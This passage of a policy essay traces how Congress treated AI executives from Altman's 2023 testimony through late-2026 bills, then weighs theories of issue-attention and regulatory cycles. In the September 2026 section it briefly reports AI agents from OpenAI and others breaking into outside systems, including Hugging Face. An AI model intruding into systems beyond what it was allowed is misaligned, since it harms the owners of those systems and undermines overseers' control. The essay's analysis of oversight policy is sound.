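Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, did question the licensing proposal. He said agencies usually end up captured by the companies they are supposed to watch, and asked why Congress should not simply let people sue. Graham preferred an agency. Blumenthal warned that companies would easily outmaneuver an agency that lacked money and scientists.

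The evening before the hearing, Altman had dined with about 60 House members. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican who is now Speaker of the House, hosted the dinner. An article excerpted on AI Now Institute's *Congress is racing to regulate AI* page contrasts the "chummy" hearing with lawmakers' clashes with the heads of Facebook and Google. Sarah West, the institute's managing director, attributed the friendly tone to intimate events such as the dinner. She also said that executives encourage the idea that AI is too hard for Congress to grasp, which moves responsibility from elected officials to the industry. The dinner alone cannot explain the senators' manner, because the guests were House members. A simpler explanation is that Altman asked for roughly what the senators already wanted to do.

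### The closed forum

On September 13, 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's majority leader, held the first of a series of private forums on AI. More than 60 senators came to hear 22 guests, including Altman, Elon Musk, Bill Gates, Sundar Pichai, Jensen Huang, union leaders, researchers and civil rights advocates. Senators could submit written questions but could not question the guests themselves. Schumer told reporters afterward that every guest had raised a hand when he asked whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI, a question general enough for all of them to agree on.

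Zuckerberg also attended as one of the experts, four months before his public apology to parents. Hawley refused to attend, saying he did not see why senators would invite "all the biggest monopolists in the world" to advise them in private. Without a public transcript, nobody can code how senators treated the guests, but the format ruled out most scrutiny.

The forums led to a report by a bipartisan working group in 2024. It recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but Congress did little to follow up, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

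Hawley and Blumenthal had published their own framework the week before the first forum. It called for an independent body to license advanced AI and for companies to be liable for harm. That December, Hawley asked the Senate to pass by unanimous consent a bill denying AI companies the protection of Section 230. Ted Cruz blocked it by objecting. He blocked a Democrat's AI bill the same way in 2026, but his resistance to such bills began before Trump returned to office.

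### The 2025 reversal

Altman's next notable appearance was on May 8, 2025, at "Winning the AI Race", a hearing of the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz by then chaired. The other witnesses were Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the computing company CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft. All four witnesses worked for companies that sell AI or the equipment behind it, and no critic like Gary Marcus testified.

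Altman told Cruz that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies released powerful AI. He said it was hard to imagine complying with fifty different sets of state rules, and he favored a single, light federal framework. Marcus, whose proposals Altman had partly endorsed in 2023, wrote that Altman now "sang an entirely different tune" and asked whether he had ever meant what he said. A kinder reading is that Altman had proposed licensing only the most capable models, and that Chinese competitors had since come much closer. But licensing was his own idea, and most of the senators who had welcomed it in 2023 were not there to ask him what had changed.

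That difference in membership matters for the claim that attitudes swing. Marcus describes a Washington that had stopped worrying about AI, and he is right about the tone, but he was comparing a Judiciary subcommittee under Blumenthal with a Commerce Committee under Cruz. As Marcus acknowledges, Hawley still wanted regulation, but the administration's opposition drowned him out. The changes in committee chairs and in the White House explain more of the shift than individual senators changing their minds.

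### The moratorium vote

Two weeks after the hearing, the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters of the moratorium put it in a budget bill because such bills cannot be filibustered and need only a simple majority in the Senate. Senate rules limit these bills to budget matters, so Cruz rewrote the provision as a condition on federal money for broadband networks.

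Even some AI companies thought the House version went too far. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a ten-year ban "too blunt". He wanted Congress to make developers disclose how they tested powerful models and how they planned to reduce the risks.

Marsha Blackburn represents Tennessee, which has a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. In late June she and Cruz agreed on a five-year moratorium with exceptions for such laws and for children's safety. She withdrew her support a day later because she had concluded the exceptions were too weak, and joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in moving to delete the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it on July 1, 2025. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it.

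The 99 to 1 count exaggerates the opposition. Cruz himself voted to delete the provision once he had lost, and many Republicans would probably have accepted the five-year version a day earlier. The vote is also weak evidence of how senators regarded AI executives. Opponents defeated the moratorium with arguments about children, artists and the right of states to make their own laws, and a senator could accept those arguments while admiring Altman.

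Trump then pursued the same policy without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it considered burdensome. The order could not itself cancel a state law, so several states went on legislating.

The White House was still courting the industry. In September 2025 Trump gave a dinner for technology leaders. PBS's *Trump will host top tech CEOs except Musk* lists Gates, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and OpenAI's Greg Brockman among the expected guests. Hawley criticized the industry in a speech the same day. Later that month he and Blumenthal introduced a bill under which the Energy Department would test advanced AI for dangers, including the loss of human control.

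### Waiting for the election, spring and summer 2026

In March 2026 the White House gave Congress an outline for a national AI law. A week later, Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) reported renewed interest in legislating but "no roadmap", and described open disagreement among Republicans about AI's effects on children and voters.

By June neither party had much reason to hurry. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* explains that Republican populists such as Hawley did not want to give AI companies anything that looked like a win. Many Democrats preferred to wait until after the midterm elections, when they might have more control over the law. Members of either party could have had these motives without changing their view of the industry over the previous year.

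Meanwhile the administration relied on voluntary cooperation. Under Executive Order 14409, companies may let the government test advanced models for cybersecurity risks up to 30 days before release. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wanted to make testing compulsory and introduced his Secure AI Development Act in July. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) reported that he had made AI a defining issue of his re-election campaign.

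The July bill was fairly mild, as *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, shows. Developers would have had to give the government access to their most capable models, but they could have released them without approval and without fixing any problems the tests found. The director of the National Security Agency would have offered guidance that companies were free to ignore, and reporting safety incidents would have been voluntary.

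### September 8 to 16, 2026

During the summer, OpenAI and other developers disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He said both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety, and warned that "people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. Other current and former employees of the two companies went public with similar fears.

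On Thursday, September 10, Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over its agents' intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, and wrote to Altman for details. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about OpenAI's models. OpenAI replied that it had investigated the incident and published a detailed report, according to ABC News. Both letters count as scrutiny because they asked for evidence about a specific event. Hawley's phrase about "AI models going rogue" was also aimed at a wider audience.

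That morning, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. The talks involved Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune. The next day, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) described disagreements about how far the bill should go.

The draft relied on a duty of care. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported on September 11 that it would make companies responsible for designing safe products and give federal courts a role. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could require developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill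 would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft would also override state AI laws. These details came from unnamed Senate aides and a lobbyist, and the senators had not published a text. If the reports were accurate, three senators, two of them Republicans, were negotiating over a power that Altman had called disastrous in Cruz's own hearing 16 months earlier.

Then leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for slowing the technology's development, and on Monday, September 14, AI-related stocks fell around the world. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes an industry urgently warning of danger while Washington was in no hurry to respond. Johnson had told CNN the day before that Congress should not smother American innovation. On Monday Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", asked when the leaders of an industry had ever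 sought regulation that could bankrupt them, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

In 2023, senators had believed Altman's warnings and welcomed his proposals. Now the president and the Speaker rejected what executives said about the danger but trusted them to handle it. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," Johnson said on September 15, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He added that companies could slow down if they wanted to, but that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium.

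Republican senators did not all agree with them. On the same Tuesday, Tillis rejected Trump's word "hoax" but thought industry should write the first rules. Thune said he was still working on the bill with Klobuchar and did not know whether it would gain any support. His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote. Several senators said their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its weekly lunch. Cantwell, a Democrat who was not part of the negotiations, demanded independent testing and opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard.

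Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their testing bill. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter obtained by Solender (2026) for *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Solender argues that the parties now cooperate mainly in crises, and points to laws that followed the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. But members were about to leave for a six-week recess lasting until after the election. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until the House passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

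Senator Kennedy, who had earlier asked Altman to suggest a regulator, planned to seek unanimous consent on September 16 for a bill requiring an AI "kill switch" controlled by companies rather than the government. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a fuller AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably after them.

By then members had at least seven proposals to choose from.

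| Proposal | What developers would have to do | The government's role |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Take part in a federal evaluation program | The Energy Department tests advanced AI, including for loss of control |
| Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune draft | Take reasonable steps to prevent harm | The commerce secretary can demand proof; Washington can block unsafe models; courts have a role |
| Warner's July bill | Give access to the most capable models before release | The National Security Agency offers non-binding guidance |
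| Obernolte–Trahan (House) | Publish safety frameworks covering catastrophic risks | The Commerce Department takes responsibility for AI safety; states lose power over AI development for three years |
| Lieu–Moran (House) | Build in a kill switch | The Department of Homeland Security can order a shutdown |
| Kennedy | Build in a kill switch | None over the switch itself |
| Sanders–Casar | Stop work on "superintelligent" AI and pause advanced development | A federal regulator writes safety rules before development resumes |

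Every bill except Warner's, Kennedy's, and Sanders and Casar's had sponsors or negotiators from both parties, which shows how widely the concern had spread. That breadth also left supporters of AI legislation divided. Some safety advocates and Democrats disliked the most developed House bill, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, because it would override state laws. Cruz had little reason to support a bill without that provision.

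### The lunch and the objection

Two weeks later, there was no longer any chance of a law before the election. On September 29, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill and that Cruz's committee would not act before the election. "I'm frustrated by that," Cruz said.

Trump, Johnson and several cabinet members had lunch that day with a group that included Huang, Zuckerberg, Amodei, Musk and Jeff Bezos of Amazon. Gold (2026), in *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings*, had predicted that the technology executives visiting Washington were "more likely to be fêted than reprimanded". Meta had settled the states' child-safety claims only a month earlier. When a reporter asked why technology leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people" (Roll Call, *Congress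 continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). His answer meets the definition of deference because he offered the executives' character as evidence that they could be trusted.

Later that day the White House released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Trump and the executives had signed. It makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the companies promised four layers of controls, including internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by their boards. The document says it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

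The commitment has some value because outside auditors may find problems that a company would miss or hide, and journalists and employees can hold a company to its public promises. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a path toward self-regulation, though one that leaves other questions of AI governance open. But a company that breaks a "morally binding" promise faces no legal penalty for the breach alone. Johnson praised the industry's principles as "robust", but promised only that lawmakers would deliberate further.

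Meanwhile, in the Senate, Warner asked for unanimous consent to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, a much stronger bill than the one he had introduced in July (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set binding technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, would have to write safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would have 30 days to report an incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

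Warner said the bill was "as pared down as possible". Brian Schatz, a Democratic co-sponsor, asked whether companies heading for the largest stock market listings in history would put safety ahead of their share price, but said he was not questioning any individual chief executive. Schatz supported a strict law because of the companies' incentives, without hostility toward the people who run them.

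Cruz said he shared the concerns about AI safety but objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He preferred a role for "independent judges" and wanted any federal standard to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". He described AI as an economic and ideological race with China, and added that Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner".

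Cruz's complaint about haste was fair, since the bill did not yet have a number and no committee had worked on its text. But he chaired the committee that could have done that work. His complaint about the Commerce Department's authority was weaker, because the draft he was negotiating reportedly gave the commerce secretary substantial powers too. His preference for judges was a real difference. Under Warner's bill a company would probably have to obey the board's standards and challenge them afterward, whereas a judge might make the government prove its case before it could stop a release. The deepest disagreement was over state laws, on which Cruz had held the same view since at least the moratorium.

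Warner presumably knew his request had little chance. He was five weeks from an election in which AI was one of his main subjects. The request forced a Republican to object in public, a common use of unanimous consent requests, but it also gave other senators a specific proposal to debate.

Hawley contradicted his party's leaders that day. In an article for *The Washington Post*, he called for mandatory testing of AI models before release, on national security grounds. He also planned a bill on AI companies' liability, the remedy he had suggested to Altman in 2023. On Wednesday, September 30, he held a hearing on AI. Altman had declined an invitation to testify that month, so Hawley did not get to publicly question the head of the company he was investigating.

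Cruz was also blocking Republicans. On the day of Hawley's hearing, he stopped a bill by Blackburn that would let people sue over AI-generated imitations of themselves, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which relied on Politico's reporting. Rand Paul blocked the Kids Online Safety Act the same day. Neither the White House's deference that week nor Hawley's suspicion was new. The warnings and intrusions had given Hawley, Warner and Blumenthal a larger audience, but they had not persuaded Trump, Johnson or Cruz to support compulsory federal testing.

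### The election and plans for 2027

Three days after the lunch, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) described an industry that enjoyed a warm welcome from Trump while it prepared for a Democratic Congress. Its leaders had also spent money on the campaign, but unlike crypto firms in 2024, they did not spend it as a bloc. OpenAI's Brockman and investors at Andreessen Horowitz were among the main backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict state regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. A candidate who favored AI regulation could therefore expect attacks from one part of the industry and help from another.

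The Democrats' victory in the Senate elections will change who sets the agenda more than it changes the range of opinions. Senators who supported a stricter law in September will control the timetable. Cruz will lose the Commerce Committee's chair, and Cantwell, who is next in line, wants strong federal standards and independent testing. As chair, she could hold a markup on them early in 2027 without Cruz's agreement.

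They will still need a few Republican votes and Trump's signature. Hawley already supports compulsory testing. Other Republicans might support it in exchange for a limit on state AI laws, which is what Cruz and the White House most want. Cantwell has said she opposes pre-emption if the federal standard is too weak, which leaves room for a bargain over a strong one. Warner and his allies might accept such a trade, but legislators from states with strict laws would risk losing those laws.

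The more ambitious plans are further from being adopted. In September Lieu privately urged Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they retook the House. Greg Casar, the House sponsor of Bernie Sanders' bill, said in November that a ban on AI that builds better AI would be a priority in the next Congress, according to Reason. The ban would be narrower than the pause he and Sanders had proposed two months earlier, but much stricter than anything Cruz or Thune was discussing.

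The outgoing Congress could technically still act in its last weeks. Schatz had wanted it to take up AI safety after the election, and Cruz had said that any committee vote would have to happen then. The Senate had not passed a general AI safety bill by December 5.

### Jensen Huang before the Banking Committee

The December 3 hearing, at which senators accused Huang of lying, was about export controls, the rules that restrict sales of sensitive technology to other countries. It was not about whether AI is safe. A year earlier, Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

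Only nine weeks before the hearing, Huang had stood beside Trump outside the White House. The senators were angry with Huang and his company over where the chips went, because they thought the chips were very valuable. Their accusations in 2026 therefore don't show that the Senate had turned against AI since it welcomed Altman in 2023.

Cruz started from much the same belief in September. He argued that the United States was in a race with China and that Congress should therefore not burden American developers with rules. The Banking Committee saw the race as a reason to restrict what an American chipmaker could sell. Senators who think highly of the technology can therefore act differently, with one protecting AI companies and another attacking one of their leaders.

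A senator who accuses a witness of lying is not necessarily hostile, since the senator may have a shipping record that contradicts the answer. The committee also targeted the administration, not just Huang. Though led by Republicans, it subpoenaed Howard Lutnick, the Republican administration's commerce secretary, whose department issues the export licenses.

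## Whether the changes of attitude form a cycle

Congress's attitudes toward social media, cryptocurrency and AI companies may change in a cycle, with deference tending to lead to hostility and hostility to deference. If so, lawmakers can anticipate the next change and prepare for it. But if each change had its own cause, the current attitude is little help in predicting the next one.

### What would count as a cycle

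A cycle is a repeated swing in which each phase helps to cause the next. A single decline and recovery in attitudes does not meet this definition, and neither do repeated swings with an outside cause. Ice cream sales, for example, rise every summer and fall every winter because of the weather.

For attitudes toward technology companies to form a cycle, each stage would have to lead to the next, roughly as follows. While members of Congress trust executives, they leave the companies alone. Some companies then do harm that rules would have prevented, and members turn against the industry. Regulators impose burdens, the companies organize against them, and customers who like the products side with the companies. Officials relent and leave the companies alone again, which leads to the next harm.

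Four rival explanations would also produce changes of attitude, but they would leave different traces in transcripts and votes.

| Explanation | What is going on | What the record would show |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle | Each phase helps to cause the next | The same members harden after a lenient period and soften after a strict one, more than once |
| One-way drift | Members learn something about an industry and do not forget it | Attitudes move in one direction and stay there when control of Congress changes |
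| Parties trading places | One party warms to the industry as the other cools | Party averages cross, the average for Congress barely moves, and hearings change when the chairs do |
| Separate reactions | Each scandal produces its own anger | Hostility follows events, falls mainly on the company involved, and fades |
| Theatre | Members perform differently but think as before | The tone changes while votes, bills and private meetings do not |

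Several of these explanations can be true at once. An election, for instance, changes who chairs the committees and also how much members grandstand, since they do so more when their party is in the minority.

The two explanations that are hardest to tell apart are a cycle and a series of separate reactions, because a scandal is part of the cycle if earlier leniency helped to cause it. FTX is a borderline case because its main American market had no federal regulator, but an American law might not have applied to the Bahamian exchange where most of the money went missing.

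Popular accounts often use "cycle" to describe a drift in one direction. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) describes a "common reform cycle" in which advocates promote a new tool, such as the car or television, problems accumulate, the public calls for intervention and policymakers respond with rules. That sequence does not include a return to deference. The article's forecast of a backlash against AI has held up fairly well since May 2025, but Congress has not yet responded with rules.

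### Why attention fades

The theory that made "cycle" a common word for this kind of politics is about public attention. In *Up and Down with Ecology*, Downs (1972) described five stages of the cycle, using the environment as an example.

1. Before the problem is public: conditions are bad, but only experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm: dramatic events make the public notice, and people believe the country can solve the problem quickly.
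3. Realizing the cost: people learn what a solution would take.
4. Gradual decline: some people get discouraged, others feel threatened or bored, and a new issue arrives.
5. After the problem: attention stays low, with occasional revivals, though the agencies and programs from the enthusiastic stage remain.

In the third stage, which matters most, voters realize that solving a problem usually costs money and takes something away from people who benefit from the present arrangement, and their enthusiasm drops. Downs thought a problem was most likely to follow this course if it hurt only a minority and came from arrangements that served many others. Harm to children from social media meets both conditions. Most teenagers do not develop eating disorders, and the recommendation systems that may contribute to them also entertain many other users, including parents.

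Downs relied on observation rather than measurement. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, also complained that he left it unclear whether government acts before the public loses interest. The timing matters since an agency created in the enthusiastic stage outlasts the enthusiasm. They coded 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions of US federal organizations between March 1933 and July 1982 and sorted them by subject. Almost every subject had a peak decade. The environment had 67 percent of its changes in the 1970s, compared with 29 percent for natural resources, which had an earlier peak in the 1930s. In five subjects that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak than before it.

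These figures support Downs's claim that a problem leaves a residue. They are weaker evidence of a cycle, since most subjects rose and fell only once. Counting by decade is also too coarse for technology politics, because the whole rise, fall and return of cryptocurrency would fit inside one of Peters and Hogwood's columns. Their paper does help with the rival explanations, because it distinguishes waves set off by events such as wars from waves that come from new political priorities, as when Ronald Reagan followed Jimmy Carter.

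Twenty years later, Nisbet (2006) still found that researchers had done little to explain or test the mechanisms behind attention cycles. The study tested several mechanisms using 25 years of *New York Times* and *Washington Post* coverage of plant biotechnology, including where the policy debate takes place, how hard interested parties lobby journalists, and which other issues compete for space.

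Attention does not always fade before government acts. *A linear approach to issue attention* (2013), a course blog post, contrasts Downs with Kersh and Morone, who use tobacco as their model for a sequence that builds toward regulation. Society begins to disapprove of a habit, research establishes the danger, campaigners demonize the users and then the industry, and a mass movement forms.

Downs's theory also explains only changes in attention, which can be friendly or hostile. The House committee that questioned crypto executives in December 2021, for example, gave them plenty of attention and a good deal of praise.

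### Why long calm ends in a rush

Punctuated equilibrium is the theory that policy changes little for long periods and then a great deal in a short burst. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (2006), Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues attribute the long periods of stability to "policy monopolies", in which a small community of specialists runs a subject out of public view, protected by the subject's favorable image. Nuclear power was once associated with cheap electricity and scientific progress. When opponents drew attention to its danger and pollution, agencies and committees that had stayed away claimed a role. Their involvement damaged the image further, and more of them joined in.

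In positive feedback, one change makes the next more likely, while negative feedback counteracts change, as a thermostat does. In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones attribute bursts of change to two habits of decision makers. The first is mimicking. Members of Congress have limited time and prefer issues that might lead to action, so they have reason to take up an issue when colleagues seem to be doing so, even if nobody's opinion of it has changed. The second is attention shifting. People consider only a few sides of a complicated issue at once, so a person can reverse position when a neglected side becomes prominent, without giving up any beliefs.

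Attention shifting could explain why senators who prize Nvidia's chips turned on Jensen Huang when the subject was China.

The evidence for the theory comes from tracking issues over decades. Press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who called it the country's most important problem, and congressional hearings on it all rose together in the late 1960s. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Afterward the three measures stopped moving together. Baumgartner and colleagues concede that nobody can say which of them was the primary cause.

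Critics of punctuated equilibrium theory have questioned both its findings and its method. Givel (2010), in *The Evolution of the Theoretical Foundations of Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, cites research on forests in the Pacific Northwest, state tobacco policy and car efficiency that looked for bursts and found none. Oregon State University's *Week 4*, a course page, reports that the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who helped devise the original theory, worried about applying it to other fields. Biologists can measure trends in the fossil record, but political scientists have no agreed measure of what counts as a small step or a burst. *Punctuated equilibrium or incrementalism in policymaking* (2019) adds that uneven outputs prove little unless researchers also measure the inputs. A government that responded smoothly to bursts of public pressure would still produce bursts of policy.

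Baumgartner and Jones describe calm and upheaval as "alternating irregularly", so they do not expect the regular return that a cycle implies. Their theory offers little help in predicting when the next upheaval will come. In *From There to Here* (2012), they answered critics by arguing that a theory matters less for being right or wrong than for the research it stimulates. That may be a fair defense of a research program, but it does not help with prediction.

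### Why demand for rules reverses

Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, comes closer to a true cycle because policy itself changes what people ask for next. The model is a subtraction:

demand for more policy = preferred level − current level

Suppose the public wants oversight of an industry to be at 60 on some scale, and it is now at 50. Demand for more oversight is then 10. If lawmakers raise oversight to 55, demand falls to 5. If they raise it to 70, demand becomes −10, and the public wants less oversight even though its preferred level is still 60.

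Wlezien tested this on annual surveys that asked whether the country spent too much, too little or the right amount in various areas. Between 1977 and 1991, each 1 percent rise in real defense appropriations lowered net support for more defense spending by about 2.7 points, after controlling for changes in Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union. The effect was much smaller for social programs, about 0.2 points, and people generally responded to total social spending rather than to each program's budget. The model did not work as well for crime, foreign aid or space. The defense result rests on only 15 yearly observations, though it held up in several checks.

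The main criticism is that the public does not know enough about policy to behave like a thermostat. Coggins, Stimson and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the Thermostat*, propose a simpler mechanism in which people notice which party holds the White House and infer the rest. Suppose Democratic policy sits at 30 and Republican policy at 70 on a left-to-right scale, and voters are divided equally into those to the left of both parties, those between them, and those to the right of both. Under a Democratic president, only the left-hand third wants government to do more. Under a Republican, the middle third does too. The share wanting more government therefore moves between 33 and 67 percent with each change of party, although no voter has changed position.

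If this is right, the thermostatic pattern should appear only where the parties reliably disagree, and the data mostly fit. Opinion moved away from the president's party on 20 of 21 long-running partisan subjects, clearly in about half of them. On regulating business it moved by about 0.4 points a year. Ten subjects without steady party differences showed no such pattern, and on science and technology opinion moved, if anything, toward the president's party. Support for equal rights simply rose over the decades.

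AI oversight could be classed as business regulation or as science and technology, and the theory's forecast depends on which. Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Ted Cruz disagree about AI oversight, so party signals are weak, and under this theory the thermostatic response should be weak too.

Wlezien had anticipated part of the criticism in the 1995 article. He reported that people responded to appropriations and not only to the president's party, but accepted that they are more likely to use such shortcuts when information is scarce. Stuart Soroka, who later extended the research with Wlezien, replies more broadly in the Niskanen Center's *How does the public move right when policy moves left*. He accepts that many individuals know little, but argues that the preferences of the public as a whole still often respond sensibly to policy.

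Both versions describe voters. Members of Congress pay attention to voters, but how a senator treats an executive also depends on committee business, donors and the senator's own convictions.

### Why reforms wear away

The theory that looks most like the politics of technology comes from financial law. Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, argues that financial firms normally get their way because they are fewer, richer and better organized than investors, who are scattered and each have little reason to spend time on regulation. A crisis gives ambitious politicians a reason to organize investors, and they pass a reform. Then public anger subsides, regulators implement the law half-heartedly and enforce it weakly, and Congress eventually cuts it back. Coffee calls this pattern the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

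Coffee's evidence is the history of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Both followed scandals or crashes, and by 2012 regulators had relaxed Dodd-Frank's rules on executive pay. Coffee (2018) updated this work and found that American policy had moved almost entirely toward deregulation since 2012. Europe did not appear to be following the same course, which suggests that the curve depends on a country's institutions rather than holding everywhere.

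In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, Roberta Romano, another scholar of financial regulation, argues instead that crisis laws are hard to revise or repeal because the American system of checks and balances protects existing laws. Repeated crises therefore produce a "one-way regulatory ratchet". Coffee replies to critics of crisis laws that the industry usually gets the laws' flaws removed soon enough.

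Romano and Coffee disagree partly about what to measure. A law can stay in force for decades, as Romano expects, while its enforcement rises and falls, as Coffee expects. Applying either theory to technology companies requires tracking enforcement as well as statutes, because a regulator can abandon a policy long before Congress changes the law behind it.

### How late correction causes swings

The thermostat and the sine curve both involve delay. Voters learn about policy after it is made, and Congress acts later still. A small invented model, which none of these scholars uses, shows the effect of delay alone.

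Let x be the gap between the oversight people want and the oversight they have. A positive x means too little oversight, and a negative x means too much. Suppose lawmakers are hostile to the industry when x is positive and deferential when it is negative. In each period they correct a fraction k of the gap, but they are working from old information, so they respond to the gap as it stood one period earlier:

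x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1)

If the gap x is 1 in two successive periods and k = 1, lawmakers correct the whole gap they saw and bring x to 0. In the next period they are still reacting to the earlier shortage, so they push x down to −1. The table shows how the gap changes from there, along with two other cases.

| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed, k = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
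| Delayed, k = 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.125 | 0 |
| No delay, k = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

With k = 1, the gap repeats every six periods forever, even without any outside disturbance after the start. With k = 0.5, the gap overshoots zero once, by a quarter of its original size, and then dies out. Without the delay, the rule becomes x(t+1) = (1 − k)·x(t), and the gap never changes sign as long as k is 1 or less.

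Substituting x(t) = r^t gives r² − r + k = 0, which yields the general result. If k is at most 1/4, r is a real number between 0 and 1, and the gap closes without overshooting. If k is above 1/4, the solutions oscillate, and the size of the swings is multiplied by the square root of k from one period to the next. The swings therefore shrink when k is between 1/4 and 1, stay the same size when it is exactly 1, and grow when it is larger. They keep going only if correction is both late and strong.

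American preferences drifted in a conservative direction through the 1970s and a liberal one through the 1980s. Wlezien inferred that policy only partly followed opinion, because otherwise preferences would have settled quickly. That inference depends on policymakers responding promptly, because preferences can also keep swinging when policymakers follow opinion faithfully but late.

The model also shows why cycles are hard to tell apart from separate reactions. With k = 0.5, a single scandal produces one overshoot and then calm, but a new scandal every few years would keep the gap moving up and down indefinitely. An observer would see irregular waves caused by both delay and outside events. The model establishes only that delay could cause such swings, and nobody has measured x or k for any technology.

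### The three histories

One-way drift best explains the change in attitudes toward social media. Anger over harm to children has lasted through Democratic and Republican majorities, and it has grown since 2021. The sequence resembles the one Kersh and Morone describe for tobacco, with internal research, an industry cast as the villain, and a movement of bereaved parents, though Congress has not taken the final step. Downs's theory fits single episodes better than the whole period. Cambridge Analytica alarmed members in 2018, but they discovered that a privacy law would be difficult, and their interest moved to censorship, monopoly, children and China. Hostility to the companies lasted after attention to privacy faded because these were all complaints about the same companies.

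Punctuated equilibrium also accounts for part of this history. The favorable image of the 1990s collapsed within about two years of the 2016 election, and one committee after another claimed a role. Campaigners who made no progress in Congress went to courts and state attorneys general, which fits Baumgartner and colleagues' point that a cause blocked in one institution may succeed in another. Coffee's curve does not fit this history, because Congress passed no general reform that the companies could wear down.

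The parties have moved in different directions on online speech. Republicans warmed to the leaders of Big Tech companies, but not all of the party changed its mind, and Democrats had been attacking those companies since 2017. Domenech goes too far in *Did Republicans Embrace Big Tech Billionaires Just As America Turned Against Them?* by arguing that "the sides have flipped" and that Republicans became the party of Big Tech when its leaders attended Trump's inauguration. Hawley and Marsha Blackburn never warmed to those leaders. Domenech's main example, the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, courted AI companies but now maintains that data center developers "got the backlash they deserve".

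Some of the hearings can be explained as political theatre, such as those of 2018, which led to no privacy law. That explanation doesn't fit the Senate's 91 to 3 vote for the Kids Online Safety Act, unless most senators were counting on the House to stop the bill.

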